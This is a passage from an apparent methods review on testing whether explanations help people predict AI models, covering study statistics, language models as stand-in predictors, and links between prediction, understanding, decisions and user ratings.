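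| | 10-point reduction ruled out | 10-point reduction not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Significant reduction | Small but detectable | Meaningful reduction |
| No significant reduction | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

Two of their comparisons showed no significant reduction in accuracy but led to different conclusions. Accuracy was 1.9 points lower with 55% correct heatmaps than with 70% correct ones, and the test ruled out a 10-point reduction, so there was no meaningful difference. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with 85% correct heatmaps than with fully correct ones, but that comparison was inconclusive because the 95% interval ran from a 14.8-point reduction to a 1.7-point increase.

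The label "meaningful reduction" is too strong for the test results. It means that accuracy fell and that the fall might exceed 10 points, but in all three comparisons with this label, the interval also included falls of less than 10 points.

A researcher can test whether explanations are useless by checking whether the data rule out a worthwhile benefit. Hase and Bansal didn't run this test, but their published intervals for the forward tests allow an approximate version. The largest benefits consistent with the data, at the one-tailed 5% level, are 13.3 points for LIME, 9.7 for Anchor, 9.0 for Decision Boundary, 5.4 for Prototype and 5.1 for Composite. If the smallest worthwhile benefit is 10 points, the data rule out a worthwhile benefit for every method except LIME, whose result is inconclusive. If it is 5 points, all five results are inconclusive.

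Because the conclusion depends so much on the margin, the researcher has to choose it before seeing the data. Small studies will rarely rule out a difference. If explanations had no effect and the standard deviation was 17.3 points, Baer and colleagues' design would rule out a 10-point difference 89% of the time with 50 people per group, but only about 40% of the time with 12.

### Regression to the mean

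People who score unusually low on one test tend to do better on the next, because their first score was partly bad luck. The same is true of groups, so a method will appear to help if its users happened to start with low scores, and to do harm if they happened to start with high ones.

Hase and Bansal checked for regression to the mean. It can't explain their largest gains, because those came from groups that had started above the overall average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it. It also can't explain the LIME result in the detector study, where the LIME group started only 1.1 points above the average of the three groups and its accuracy fell by 9.7 points.

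The usual remedy in a study with several groups is to adjust for the first score instead of subtracting it. Suppose two randomly assigned groups start at 60% and 66%, and both reach 68% after different explanations. Comparing changes puts the first group 6 points ahead, while comparing final scores shows no difference. If each extra point on the first test predicts an extra half point on the final test, the second group should have finished 3 points ahead. Since the groups tied, the adjusted difference is 3 points in favour of the first group's explanations. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) adjusted in this way for each person's performance on two practice puzzles.

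### Several tests and decisions made in advance

The more tests a study runs, the more likely it is that at least one will be significant by chance. Hase and Bansal's two main tables contain 20 tests, two of which gave p-values below .05. If no method had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of getting two or more such p-values would be about 26%. The tests aren't independent, since both tables use the same answers, but the calculation shows why two significant results in 20 are weak evidence of an effect.

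The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) tested four hypotheses, so it required p-values below .0125. Neither of Hase and Bansal's two results would pass the threshold for 20 tests (.0025). The LIME result in the detector study would pass if we counted only the three tests of the methods (.0167), but not if we also counted the nine tests for individual detectors (.0042).

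Baer and colleagues didn't correct for making five comparisons, arguing that each answers a separate question. This is reasonable if readers care about each comparison individually. The same argument would not justify testing ten explanation methods and reporting that one of them works. The choice made no difference here, because all three significant reductions would have passed the stricter threshold of .01.

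Researchers can also change a result by excluding participants, often without meaning to. If one LIME student accounted for eight of the 21 lost answers, excluding that student for working too fast would shrink the fall from 9.7 points to 6.6. Researchers therefore have to set a specific exclusion rule before they have the data. Guo and colleagues planned to exclude anyone who left predictions unfinished, gave the same answer to all seven items in more than one block, or had a median response time below five seconds.

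Preregistration lets others check such commitments, because the researcher files a dated plan before collecting data. For a forward-simulation study, the plan should name one main outcome in percentage points, the comparisons that matter, the number of people and items, and the exclusion rules. It should also specify the statistical model, how to simplify that model if it fails, and how large an effect must be to be worthwhile. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards if they label those results exploratory, as in *First Impressions* (2026).

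## Language models as the system explained and as stand-in predictors

Researchers ask people to predict what a language model will answer, and they also have language models make these predictions in place of people. Some studies do both at once, and their largest gains come from the stand-in models rather than people.

### Why self-explanations are hard to test

A self-explanation usually contains the answer it explains. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth told the models to end every explanation with "So the answer is" followed by yes or no. Such an explanation leaks the answer, so a test has to ask for predictions on inputs other than the one explained.

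A self-explanation is about one answer, and it may not help people predict the model's answer to an unrelated question. Knowing why a model answered that a monkey would not outlive a human doesn't help anyone predict its answer to a question about bowling. Most researchers therefore use counterfactual simulation, which tests predictions on altered versions of the same question, where the explanation has a fair chance of being relevant.

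Scoring is harder too, because language models write free text. Suppose the model answers "British engineer Arthur Woolf" and a participant predicts "Arthur Woolf". An exact-match rule counts this as wrong. A common alternative, the F1 score, measures word overlap. Both predicted words appear in the model's answer (1.0) and they make up half of its words (0.5), so the F1 score is 0.67. Many studies avoid the problem by asking only yes-or-no questions.

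People also expect a capable model to be right, so on a factual question they may predict the correct answer. A strong model may make too few errors for a balanced test, but researchers can instead ask questions with no objectively correct answer, such as moral dilemmas.

### Twenty-eight people predict GPT-4

The January study used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. In the first phase, they saw a question, the answer from a "robot" (GPT-4) and an altered question. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted the robot's new answer and wrote a short reason. In the second phase, they saw the same material with GPT-4's explanation added. Hong and Roth call this a forward simulation experiment because it has two phases, but the task was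 counterfactual simulation because participants saw the original answer.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. It explained that Oscars have the wrong shape, serve another purpose and would probably get damaged. The altered question supposed that someone had modified the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of pins. This change removes the objection about shape but leaves the one about purpose, so a reader could reasonably predict either answer.

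Hong and Roth altered the questions in seven ways. The table gives simulation accuracy, with 100 predictions in each cell except the last row.

| How the altered question was made | Without explanations | With explanations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Llama-3.3 wrote it | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Reversing an assumption | 36% | 40% | +4 |
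| Adding background facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replacing a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Strengthening or weakening a word such as "all" | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

The overall gain is about 14 correct predictions in 700, or one for every two participants. The paper reports no significance test. If all the predictions were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to +7 points. McNemar's test would be more sensitive, because participants answered the same questions twice. But with a net gain of 14, it gives p < .05 only if 50 or fewer of the 700 answers changed between phases. It also ignores the correlation between one person's answers.

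The gain is therefore indistinguishable from noise on the published figures. If the changes in people's scores varied as much as in the chocolate-bar study, 28 participants would be enough to detect a gain of about 7 points, but detecting a gain of 2 points would take around 370. The study also had no repetition group, so any real improvement could come from seeing the questions a second time. Hong and Roth's claim that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as language models is too strong.

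Participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, although their predictions were hardly more accurate. Some of their written reasons suggest how this can happen. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how persuasive details lead people from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

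The 36% in the row for reversed assumptions is worse than guessing. GPT-4 had written these questions so that the correct answer would change. Participants may have expected the robot to notice the change, and so been wrong whenever it kept its first answer. The high scores in the next three rows are less impressive than they look, because a participant could have scored well by always predicting the original answer. Across the full question sets, the models kept that answer on about 65% of questions with added facts and 60% of those with a changed word.

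### Why the language models gained more

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two stand-in predictors. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 30 points from step-by-step reasoning and 32 from explanations written after the answer. GPT-4.1, the stronger predictor, gained 15 and 16 points.

Much of this difference from the human result comes from the scoring. People had to answer every item, but the stand-ins could decline to guess, and the researchers counted that as wrong. GPT-4.1's predictions of GPT-4's answers to GPT-4's own altered questions are typical:

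| | Without explanations | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions attempted | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Accuracy on all questions, as published | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy on all questions, if guesses on the rest were right half the time | 77.6% | 85.0% |

The published gain of 14.9 points shrinks to about 7 under the rule that people had to follow. Across all the conditions, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose by only about 2 points on average. Its gain was also small on the questions with added facts, where people gained the most. GPT-4.1 attempted about 96% of these when given no explanation, and explanations of GPT-4's answers raised its accuracy by less than 2 points.

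The stand-ins also matched individual human predictions poorly. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same yes-or-no prediction as people about 60% of the time, and the stronger model, GPT-4.1, did no better, at about 57%. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

### Does the explanation describe the model or the question?

Other studies also leave it uncertain whether self-explanations help people predict a model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* used human annotators and found that models often don't answer altered questions as their explanations would suggest. But the annotators always saw the explanation, so the study had no baseline for measuring whether it helped them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Limpijankit et al., 2025) extended the method to text-generation tasks and found that explanations help more on tasks that depend on skill than on tasks that depend on knowledge. In *A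 Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) argue that self-explanations help predict model behaviour.

In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with feature attributions without human participants. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to 1,204 other questions about the same passages. The attributions identified the sentence or word in the passage that most influenced the answer, and a template turned this into an English sentence.

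| Explanation | Gain in exact matches, in points (range over three models) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attributions rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |

These gains are hard to interpret because the prompt printed in the paper doesn't include the passage. GPT-5-mini had to predict answers about a text it wasn't given, so an explanation that quoted or described the text supplied some of the missing information. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised exact matches by 4.5 points for one of the models, Llama. The most influential sentence raised them by 16.9 points, so choosing the sentence by its influence did help, but it may have helped by revealing more about the passage rather than about the model.

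As a control, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and had it predict a different model's answers, which amounts to a sham explanation with realistic content. The table shows the gain in exact matches, in points.

| Whose reasoning GPT-5-mini saw | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
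| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Reasoning from another model produced between 79% and 98% of the gain that the model's own reasoning produced. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, and at most about a fifth was specific to the model. Any study of self-explanations could include this control, whether the predictors are people or stand-in models.

The result also depended on the stand-in. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9 for Llama, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning fell only from 24.0 to 17.9. Hong and Roth then trained a small model, which could read the passage, to imitate each of the three models, with or without their explanations as extra training material. Influential sentences changed its accuracy by a point or less, as one would expect if they had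 helped the stand-ins mainly by supplying missing text, though training on explanations also differs from reading them in other ways.

### SimEvals: a program trained on what participants see

Chen and colleagues proposed stand-ins in 2022 as a way to choose which explanations deserve a human study. Their method, SimEvals, works in three steps:

1. Turn everything a participant would see for one case, including the explanation, into a list of numbers, and pair it with the correct response.
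2. Train a small neural network on many such pairs.
3. Measure its accuracy on new cases, and repeat with each kind of explanation and with none.

If a network does well, the explanation must contain usable information. Chen and colleagues compared the network's accuracy with that of people on three tasks. For the first, they took the human results from Hase and Bansal. For each of the other two, they recruited 80 online workers, 20 per condition. The second task was to say whether a furniture item's predicted price would rise if the item were longer. The third was to spot a fault in a model's training data, using charts that summarised 1,000 cases. The network's accuracy figures for the first two tasks come from training on 16 examples.

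| Task | Condition | Network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the income classifier | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Effect of a longer item on price | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | Generalized additive model | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Spotting the data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
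| | Generalized additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

On the second and third tasks, the network identified the explanations that helped people, and the differences in human performance were significant. LIME did best on one task but not the other, so the result wasn't just a bias towards one method. The network was a less reliable guide to the size of the benefit. It used LIME almost perfectly on the furniture task, while the 20 people with LIME had a standard deviation of 28 points, because some worked out how to use the numbers and others didn't. Chen and colleagues advise acting only on large gaps between explanations, and present SimEvals as preparation for a human study, not a replacement.

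The evidence on forward simulation is much weaker. The human figures for LIME and Anchor pool Hase and Bansal's forward and counterfactual tests. With only three conditions, a random ranking would match the human ranking one time in six. The network was also given the explanation of each test case, which Hase and Bansal's students did not see in the forward test.

That last difference let the answer leak, because the LIME explanation included LIME's own prediction for the case. When Chen and colleagues kept only the feature weights, the network's accuracy with LIME after 16 examples fell from 94.2% to 86.3%, slightly below Anchor's 89.2%. Anchor also led after 32 and 100 examples, though by margins small enough to be noise. So the match with the human ranking depended on the leak. A leak also explains why SHAP did well when Chen and colleagues tried it on this task.

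### ALMANACS and ConSim: a language model reads the explanations

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a forward-simulation test in which GPT-4 predicts how two small language models answer yes-or-no questions. The questions cover 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and harmful requests. Each question came from a template with five blanks, and some of the phrases used to fill them appeared only in the test questions. The templates solve the problem of unrelated questions, because an explanation of a model's answer in one scenario can be relevant to another scenario with the same structure.

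For each test question, GPT-4 received the ten most similar training questions with the model's answers and explanations of those answers, but no explanation for the test question. It then estimated the probability that the model would say yes. Mills and colleagues scored the estimate by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's actual probability, where 0 is a perfect score. Predicting 60% when the true figure is 80% gives a divergence of about 0.09, and typical scores were close to that.

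Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation: similar questions with clearly different answers, self-explanations, and two types of feature attribution. Averaged over all topics, none led to better predictions than giving no explanation. Studies with people have also produced many null results, but this is weak evidence that a stand-in resembles people, because a predictor that ignored every explanation would produce the same result. Mills and colleagues therefore checked that GPT-4 predicted better when it received explanations known to be true. They describe its results as "broadly consistent" with human evaluation, with some disagreements.

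ConSim, a 2025 framework by Poché and colleagues, tests concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier's internal activity as a small set of ideas, each represented by a few words. A classifier that sorts biographies by profession might have a concept labelled "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" that counts towards "dentist". A language model standing in for a person reads 20 examples and the classifier's outputs for them, with or without the concepts, then predicts the outputs for 20 more. Poché and colleagues found similar rankings of the explanation methods across datasets, classifiers and stand-in models, but this doesn't show whether people would rank the methods the same way.

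### When the stand-in bypasses the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) repeated and extended the ConSim experiments, and found that stand-ins may make nearly the same predictions with or without explanations. The researchers used four language models as stand-ins and six text datasets. They tested feature attributions and written explanations as well as concepts, and repeated each test with 50 different samples.

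The most informative condition contained no explanations and no learning examples. The stand-in saw only a task description, the class names and the text to classify, so it had no information about the classifier. It still matched the classifier on more than 70% of items in several collections. The classifier was wrong on half the items, so even a stand-in that matched every correct output would also have to match 40% of the wrong ones to reach 70%. Language models and classifiers evidently make the same mistakes on some texts.

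Adding examples and explanations changed few predictions. Any two versions of the prompt, including the one with only class names, led to the same prediction on 77% to 90% of items. For three of the four stand-ins, concepts added about one to three points, while attributions and written explanations added less or nothing. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, generally did worse with explanations.

On IMDB film reviews, the stand-ins behaved like participants who ignore the instructions and judge the texts themselves. With only the class names, they gave the true label more than 90% of the time, and no version of the prompt raised their agreement with the classifier above 53%. Telling the stand-ins to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it didn't fix this, and it generally lowered scores across the collections.

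The stand-ins also failed to distinguish good explanations from poor ones. On one set of biographies, one method displayed a concept about dentistry for "dentist" and another displayed one about scholarship and professors, yet both methods scored 71.2%. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the stand-in couldn't rely on its own answer.

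Disguising the class names didn't solve the problem, because of the leak described earlier. The "explanation" consisting only of the real class names scored 2 points higher than the best genuine method and 14 points higher than no explanation.

All four stand-ins had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so larger models might make better use of explanations. They would also be better at the classification task itself, which would make bypassing easier.

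### What this means for the other stand-ins

ConSim is the most vulnerable, because the same procedure produced these results. Its rankings with real class names rest on very small differences, and its rankings with disguised names need to be compared with the class-name "explanation".

ALMANACS is better protected because its questions have no true answer for GPT-4 to fall back on, and because GPT-4 did respond to explanations known to be true. But GPT-4 could still predict from the ten similar examples, or from its own expectations of how language models answer such questions. The null result might therefore mean that the explanations were uninformative, or that they added nothing to what GPT-4 could get from those sources.

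The stand-ins in the January study answered factual questions on which they already had a good deal of information, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as GPT-4, the model it was predicting. In the example above, GPT-4.1 was right on 86% of attempted questions before it was given any explanation. Giving it another model's explanations, as Hong and Roth did in June, would show how much of the gain from explanations depended on their being GPT-4's own.

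SimEvals has the opposite weakness. Its network has no prior knowledge of professions or films, so it can't solve the task from general knowledge. But it uses every decimal place, without the effort and forgetting that limit people, and picks up any information leaked through the numbers. It is therefore likely to overestimate what people would get from a complicated explanation.

A different approach is to imitate how people reason with an explanation. CoXAM (2026), a computer model that does this, was checked on 340 people, while SimEvals was checked on 80 for each of its two new tasks. Such a model can still be wrong about explanation formats and tasks it wasn't checked on, so it needs new human data when either changes.

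### What to screen and what to leave to people

A stand-in is most useful for rejecting explanations and test items before anyone pays participants. A sensible order is:

1. Have it try to answer from whatever explanations stay visible during the test, to check for leaks.
2. Give it the test items with no information about the model. If it scores 70% or more on a two-choice test, replace some of the items.
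3. Give it an explanation that is known to be true, then one from another model. If its score doesn't rise with the first, or rises just as much with the second, ignore its ranking of the candidates.
4. Drop a candidate only if it loses by a wide margin with several different stand-ins, all of which had to answer every item.

Testing only the best methods with people can greatly reduce the number of participants required. With the variation seen in the chocolate-bar study, estimating each method's benefit with a standard error of 2 points takes about 111 people per group. Testing ten methods and a baseline would take about 1,220 people, while testing the two best methods and a baseline would take about 330.

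Only tests with people can show whether they read an explanation, understand its format and remember it, and whether their confidence rises faster than their accuracy. Human tests are also needed to measure the size of the benefit, since the gains for stand-in models have ranged from half to many times the human gains. A researcher who can afford another 111 participants should add one method that the stand-ins rejected. If it helps people as much as the methods that passed, the screening was unreliable, and other rejected methods may be worth testing too.

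## What better prediction does and does not show

Most researchers who ask people to predict a model want to learn whether people understand it, whether they will make better decisions with its help, and which explanations to give them. Simulation accuracy alone isn't enough to answer these questions, and an explanation that doesn't improve it may still be useful.

### From prediction to understanding

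The peaks-and-valleys experiment by Baer and colleagues is well suited to checking whether people who predict well also understand, because the researchers wrote the AI's rule and could compare people's descriptions with it. Each randomly wandering curve had 200 points, and the decisive peak or valley took up 30 of them. The random part produced bumps of a similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the decisive one.

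The researchers made heatmaps less correct by sliding the highlighted stretch sideways. At 70% correctness, 70% of the stretch covered the peak or valley and 30% covered an irrelevant part of the curve beside it. Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps at only one level of correctness.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Simulation accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Named the right pattern |
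|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

The average of 69.0% combines two kinds of people. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test items, a score that someone guessing would reach about once in 170 attempts. Many of the others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly. An average alone cannot distinguish an explanation that works very well for half of its readers from one that helps everybody a little.

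After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 high scorers in the group with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks or valleys, nine named something else, and two said they had found no pattern. So nearly half of the people who predicted well couldn't state the rule.

Baer and colleagues offer two possible reasons. These people may have learned to connect the shape under the highlight with a class without forming a correct idea of how the AI decides. Or they may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words, since few people are used to describing abstract curves. The coding was also imprecise. Two coders initially disagreed on 27 of the 200 descriptions, and a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. Such imprecision may help explain the opposite mismatch at 85% correctness, where nine of the 17 people who named the right pattern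 scored below 80%.

The researchers defend their measure by arguing, following Speith and colleagues, that understanding consists of several abilities. Predicting a model's output is one and stating its rule is another. Success at either is evidence of understanding, but neither captures all of it. This defence is reasonable, but it means that a study measuring only prediction shows only that people can predict the model on cases like the ones tested.

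People who use a shortcut to predict a model may fail on other cases. Suppose a loan classifier rejects anyone with a low credit score and anyone who asks for more than $20,000. If all the learning examples are small loans, participants may conclude that only the score matters. They will then predict perfectly on small loans but badly on large ones. A researcher who wants to claim that participants can do more than predict the model should include items where the likely shortcuts and the real rule lead to different predictions, and ask participants to state the rule.

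The simulated AI in this experiment also never made a mistake, so the rule for predicting it was the same as the rule for classifying the curves. High scorers might have learned about the curves without thinking about the AI. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's accuracy and the correctness of the explanations separately. Participants would then sometimes see a correct explanation of a faulty decision, and researchers could test whether they noticed the fault.

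### From prediction to better decisions

The meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, which compared predicting an AI's decisions with making decisions oneself, used two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw one kind for 12 meals and the other for another 12.

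| Accuracy | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI, all meals (183 people) | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Deciding, when the AI's recommendation was right (65 people) | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding, when the AI's recommendation was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Only the 15-point difference in the bottom row is significant (p = .01). Someone who ran only the prediction task would have judged the two kinds equally good and missed that photographs helped people catch the AI's mistakes. The photographs may have helped by letting people compare dishes. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error that is obvious when the two dishes appear side by side.

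Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the difference is probably real. Averaged over all the meals, though, the two kinds of explanation tied in both tasks. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, so the figures for decisions imply overall accuracies of about 74% with photographs and 73% with ingredients.

The prediction task was also a weak test of forward simulation. Participants had no learning examples and saw the explanation for the meal they had to predict. The screen also showed the meal's true fat content, and the AI was right on 18 of the 24 meals. Someone who ignored the explanations and compared the fat content with the threshold would therefore have matched the AI 75% of the time, while participants averaged 64%. A test with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, and with explanations to study beforehand, might have separated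 the two kinds of explanation. The experiment therefore shows that one prediction task failed to detect something important for decisions, but other prediction tasks might detect it.

Explanations improved decisions. People were right on 46% of meals without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The prediction task had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations also improved prediction.

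People can become better at predicting a model without making better use of it, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments, and those with a model saw the same predictions. Only the presentation varied. The model used either two or eight of an apartment's features, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. The formula with two features was

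price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people each considered 12 test apartments. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had strange layouts. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the model's formula gives a price of $1,516,000 for it. The model adds $350,000 for each extra bathroom, even when there is only one bedroom.

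People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions more accurately than people in the other groups. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-feature model and no formula. Participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's figures. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula corrected the inflated price less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave very similar results.

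More information didn't always improve prediction. People who saw the eight-feature formula guessed the model's output less accurately than any other group, including people who saw no formula.

Anchoring may explain why a clear formula made people worse at correcting a mistake. Participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate, and those with the two-feature formula had guessed a price close to the model's. People without a formula had guessed lower because they often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. Another possibility is that the formula took up so much attention that people overlooked the layout.

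The last two experiments help to separate these accounts. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they had heard of the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured the revision as

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and moves to $1,000,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weights did not differ significantly between people with the two-feature formula and people with the hidden eight-feature model. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes as well as people who did not.

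The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction. Half of the participants also saw a warning about each apartment with an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the price less when there was no warning, but the difference was no longer significant when there was one. Since nobody had guessed the model's prediction, anchoring on their own guess can't fully explain the smaller corrections, and distraction fits the results better.

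A further risk is that people may adopt a model's rule as they learn to predict it, and so adopt its mistakes too. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants gave first estimates before seeing the model's predictions. The estimates of those who had seen the two-feature formula were closer to those predictions than other people's were. These participants had apparently started to value apartments the way the model did.

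These experiments were not strict forward-simulation tests, because the formula stayed on the screen and people could predict the model's output by arithmetic without having learned anything. The researchers also paid participants a flat sum, so low effort may have affected the results. In the 2021 version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues add that people who correct a model's mistake don't necessarily understand why the model made it.

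Both sets of experiments are compatible with Baer and colleagues' claim that prediction is a minimal requirement, because an explanation can meet that requirement without improving decisions.

Help can improve decisions without improving prediction, which makes this claim harder to defend. The warning about unusual apartments, for example, moved people's estimates away from the model's inflated prices without explaining how the model worked. Prediction therefore seems to be a minimum requirement only when a decision depends on anticipating the model, as when a loan officer chooses which applications to send to it. People who see every output and only need to catch the bad ones may benefit more from a warning. To claim that explanations improve decisions, a researcher has to measure decisions and report their accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

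### From liking to usefulness

There is fairly consistent evidence that people can't tell which explanations help them, though it is weaker than the usual summary suggests. If they could tell, researchers could skip the prediction task and ask for ratings.

Hase and Bansal compared explanation ratings with prediction accuracy only in their counterfactual test. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for the income data. They caution that this doesn't show that ratings and accuracy are unrelated. A gain of five points per step would total about 30 points across the seven-point scale, so the data don't rule out a strong relationship.

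On tabular data, the method with the highest average rating, LIME (5.36), also had the largest gain in accuracy. Across all five methods, the rankings by rating and by gain agreed weakly, with rank correlations of about 0.3 for tabular data and 0.4 for text. Five methods are too few to establish whether the two rankings agree or disagree.

The mismatch was clearer in the detector study by Schoenegger and colleagues. Students rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it showed why the detector made its decision, whether they now better understood how the detector worked, and whether it would help them in the next round of predictions.

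| Method | Shows why | Understand how | Will help me predict | Actual change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.31 | −9.7 points |
| SHAP | 3.06 | 2.86 | 2.84 | +2.3 points |
| Anchor | 2.57 | 2.48 | 2.51 | +0.5 points |

On average, the LIME group expected the explanations to help and then did worse. The researchers suspect that LIME's shorter explanations played a part. They also think students may have confused learning about the detector with learning how human and machine writing differ. Each student rated only one method, with a dozen students per method, so the ranking could partly reflect who was in each group.

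Baer and colleagues' results suggest that ratings might be more informative when the explanations are correct. Their participants rated five statements about the explanations, such as whether they were helpful or complete. These ratings correlated strongly with each other (.65 to .83), so they probably measured one general impression. With fully correct heatmaps, they also correlated with simulation accuracy (.28 to .43). At the lower levels of correctness, most of the correlations with accuracy were close to zero.

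Part of that drop was almost inevitable. If everyone guessed on 20 items, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 11.2 points. The actual standard deviations were 13.1 points at 70% correctness and 12.5 at 55%, so most of the differences between people in these groups were luck, which no rating could track. The group at 85% correctness is more informative because some people in it really were better than others, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. Even in that group, most of the ratings were unrelated to accuracy.

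Even with fully correct heatmaps, higher ratings went with slightly higher accuracy only among people who scored at least 80% (correlations of .21 to .33). Ratings had no clear relationship to accuracy among the lower scorers, who were the ones who needed help (−.15 to .10). Both groups were small (23 and 28 people), and the researchers advise caution because they split people by the same score they were trying to explain.

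Absolute levels of agreement are also unreliable. When heatmaps were 55% correct, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although nobody in that group scored above 75%. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. Designers of real explanations seldom know how correct the explanations are, so they can't tell whether their users' ratings are informative.

Which explanations people prefer also depends on their task. In the meal experiments, 62% of people predicting the AI preferred the explanations with similar meals. Among those making decisions, 63% preferred the lists of ingredients, which made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this difference to effort. People in the prediction task had to study the explanations, and preferred the kind that took less thought. People making decisions could skim a list of ingredients and accept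 the recommendation, and may have taken the more demanding format as a sign of competence.

A small follow-up supports this: when 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Having to talk about the explanations probably made them pay closer attention. Researchers who want to know which explanations people will choose to read should collect ratings while people do the real task in their usual way, but they still need to measure performance to find out which explanations help.

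### From no gain to a useless explanation

The hotel-review study by Arora and colleagues shows how an explanation can fail one test and pass another. Its 173 participants worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. After predicting the model's output for a review, they had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence, without changing the writer's opinion of the hotel. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they could not invent a rude receptionist.

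The model's confidence updated as people typed, during both training and testing. The table gives the results for the more accurate model, a neural network called BERT. Simulation accuracy covers all 30 reviews, because participants always predicted the model's output for a review before seeing the explanation for it. The other columns cover only the test reviews.

| Explanation during training | Simulation accuracy | Average fall in the model's confidence (points) | Reviews whose output changed |
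|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simpler model | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
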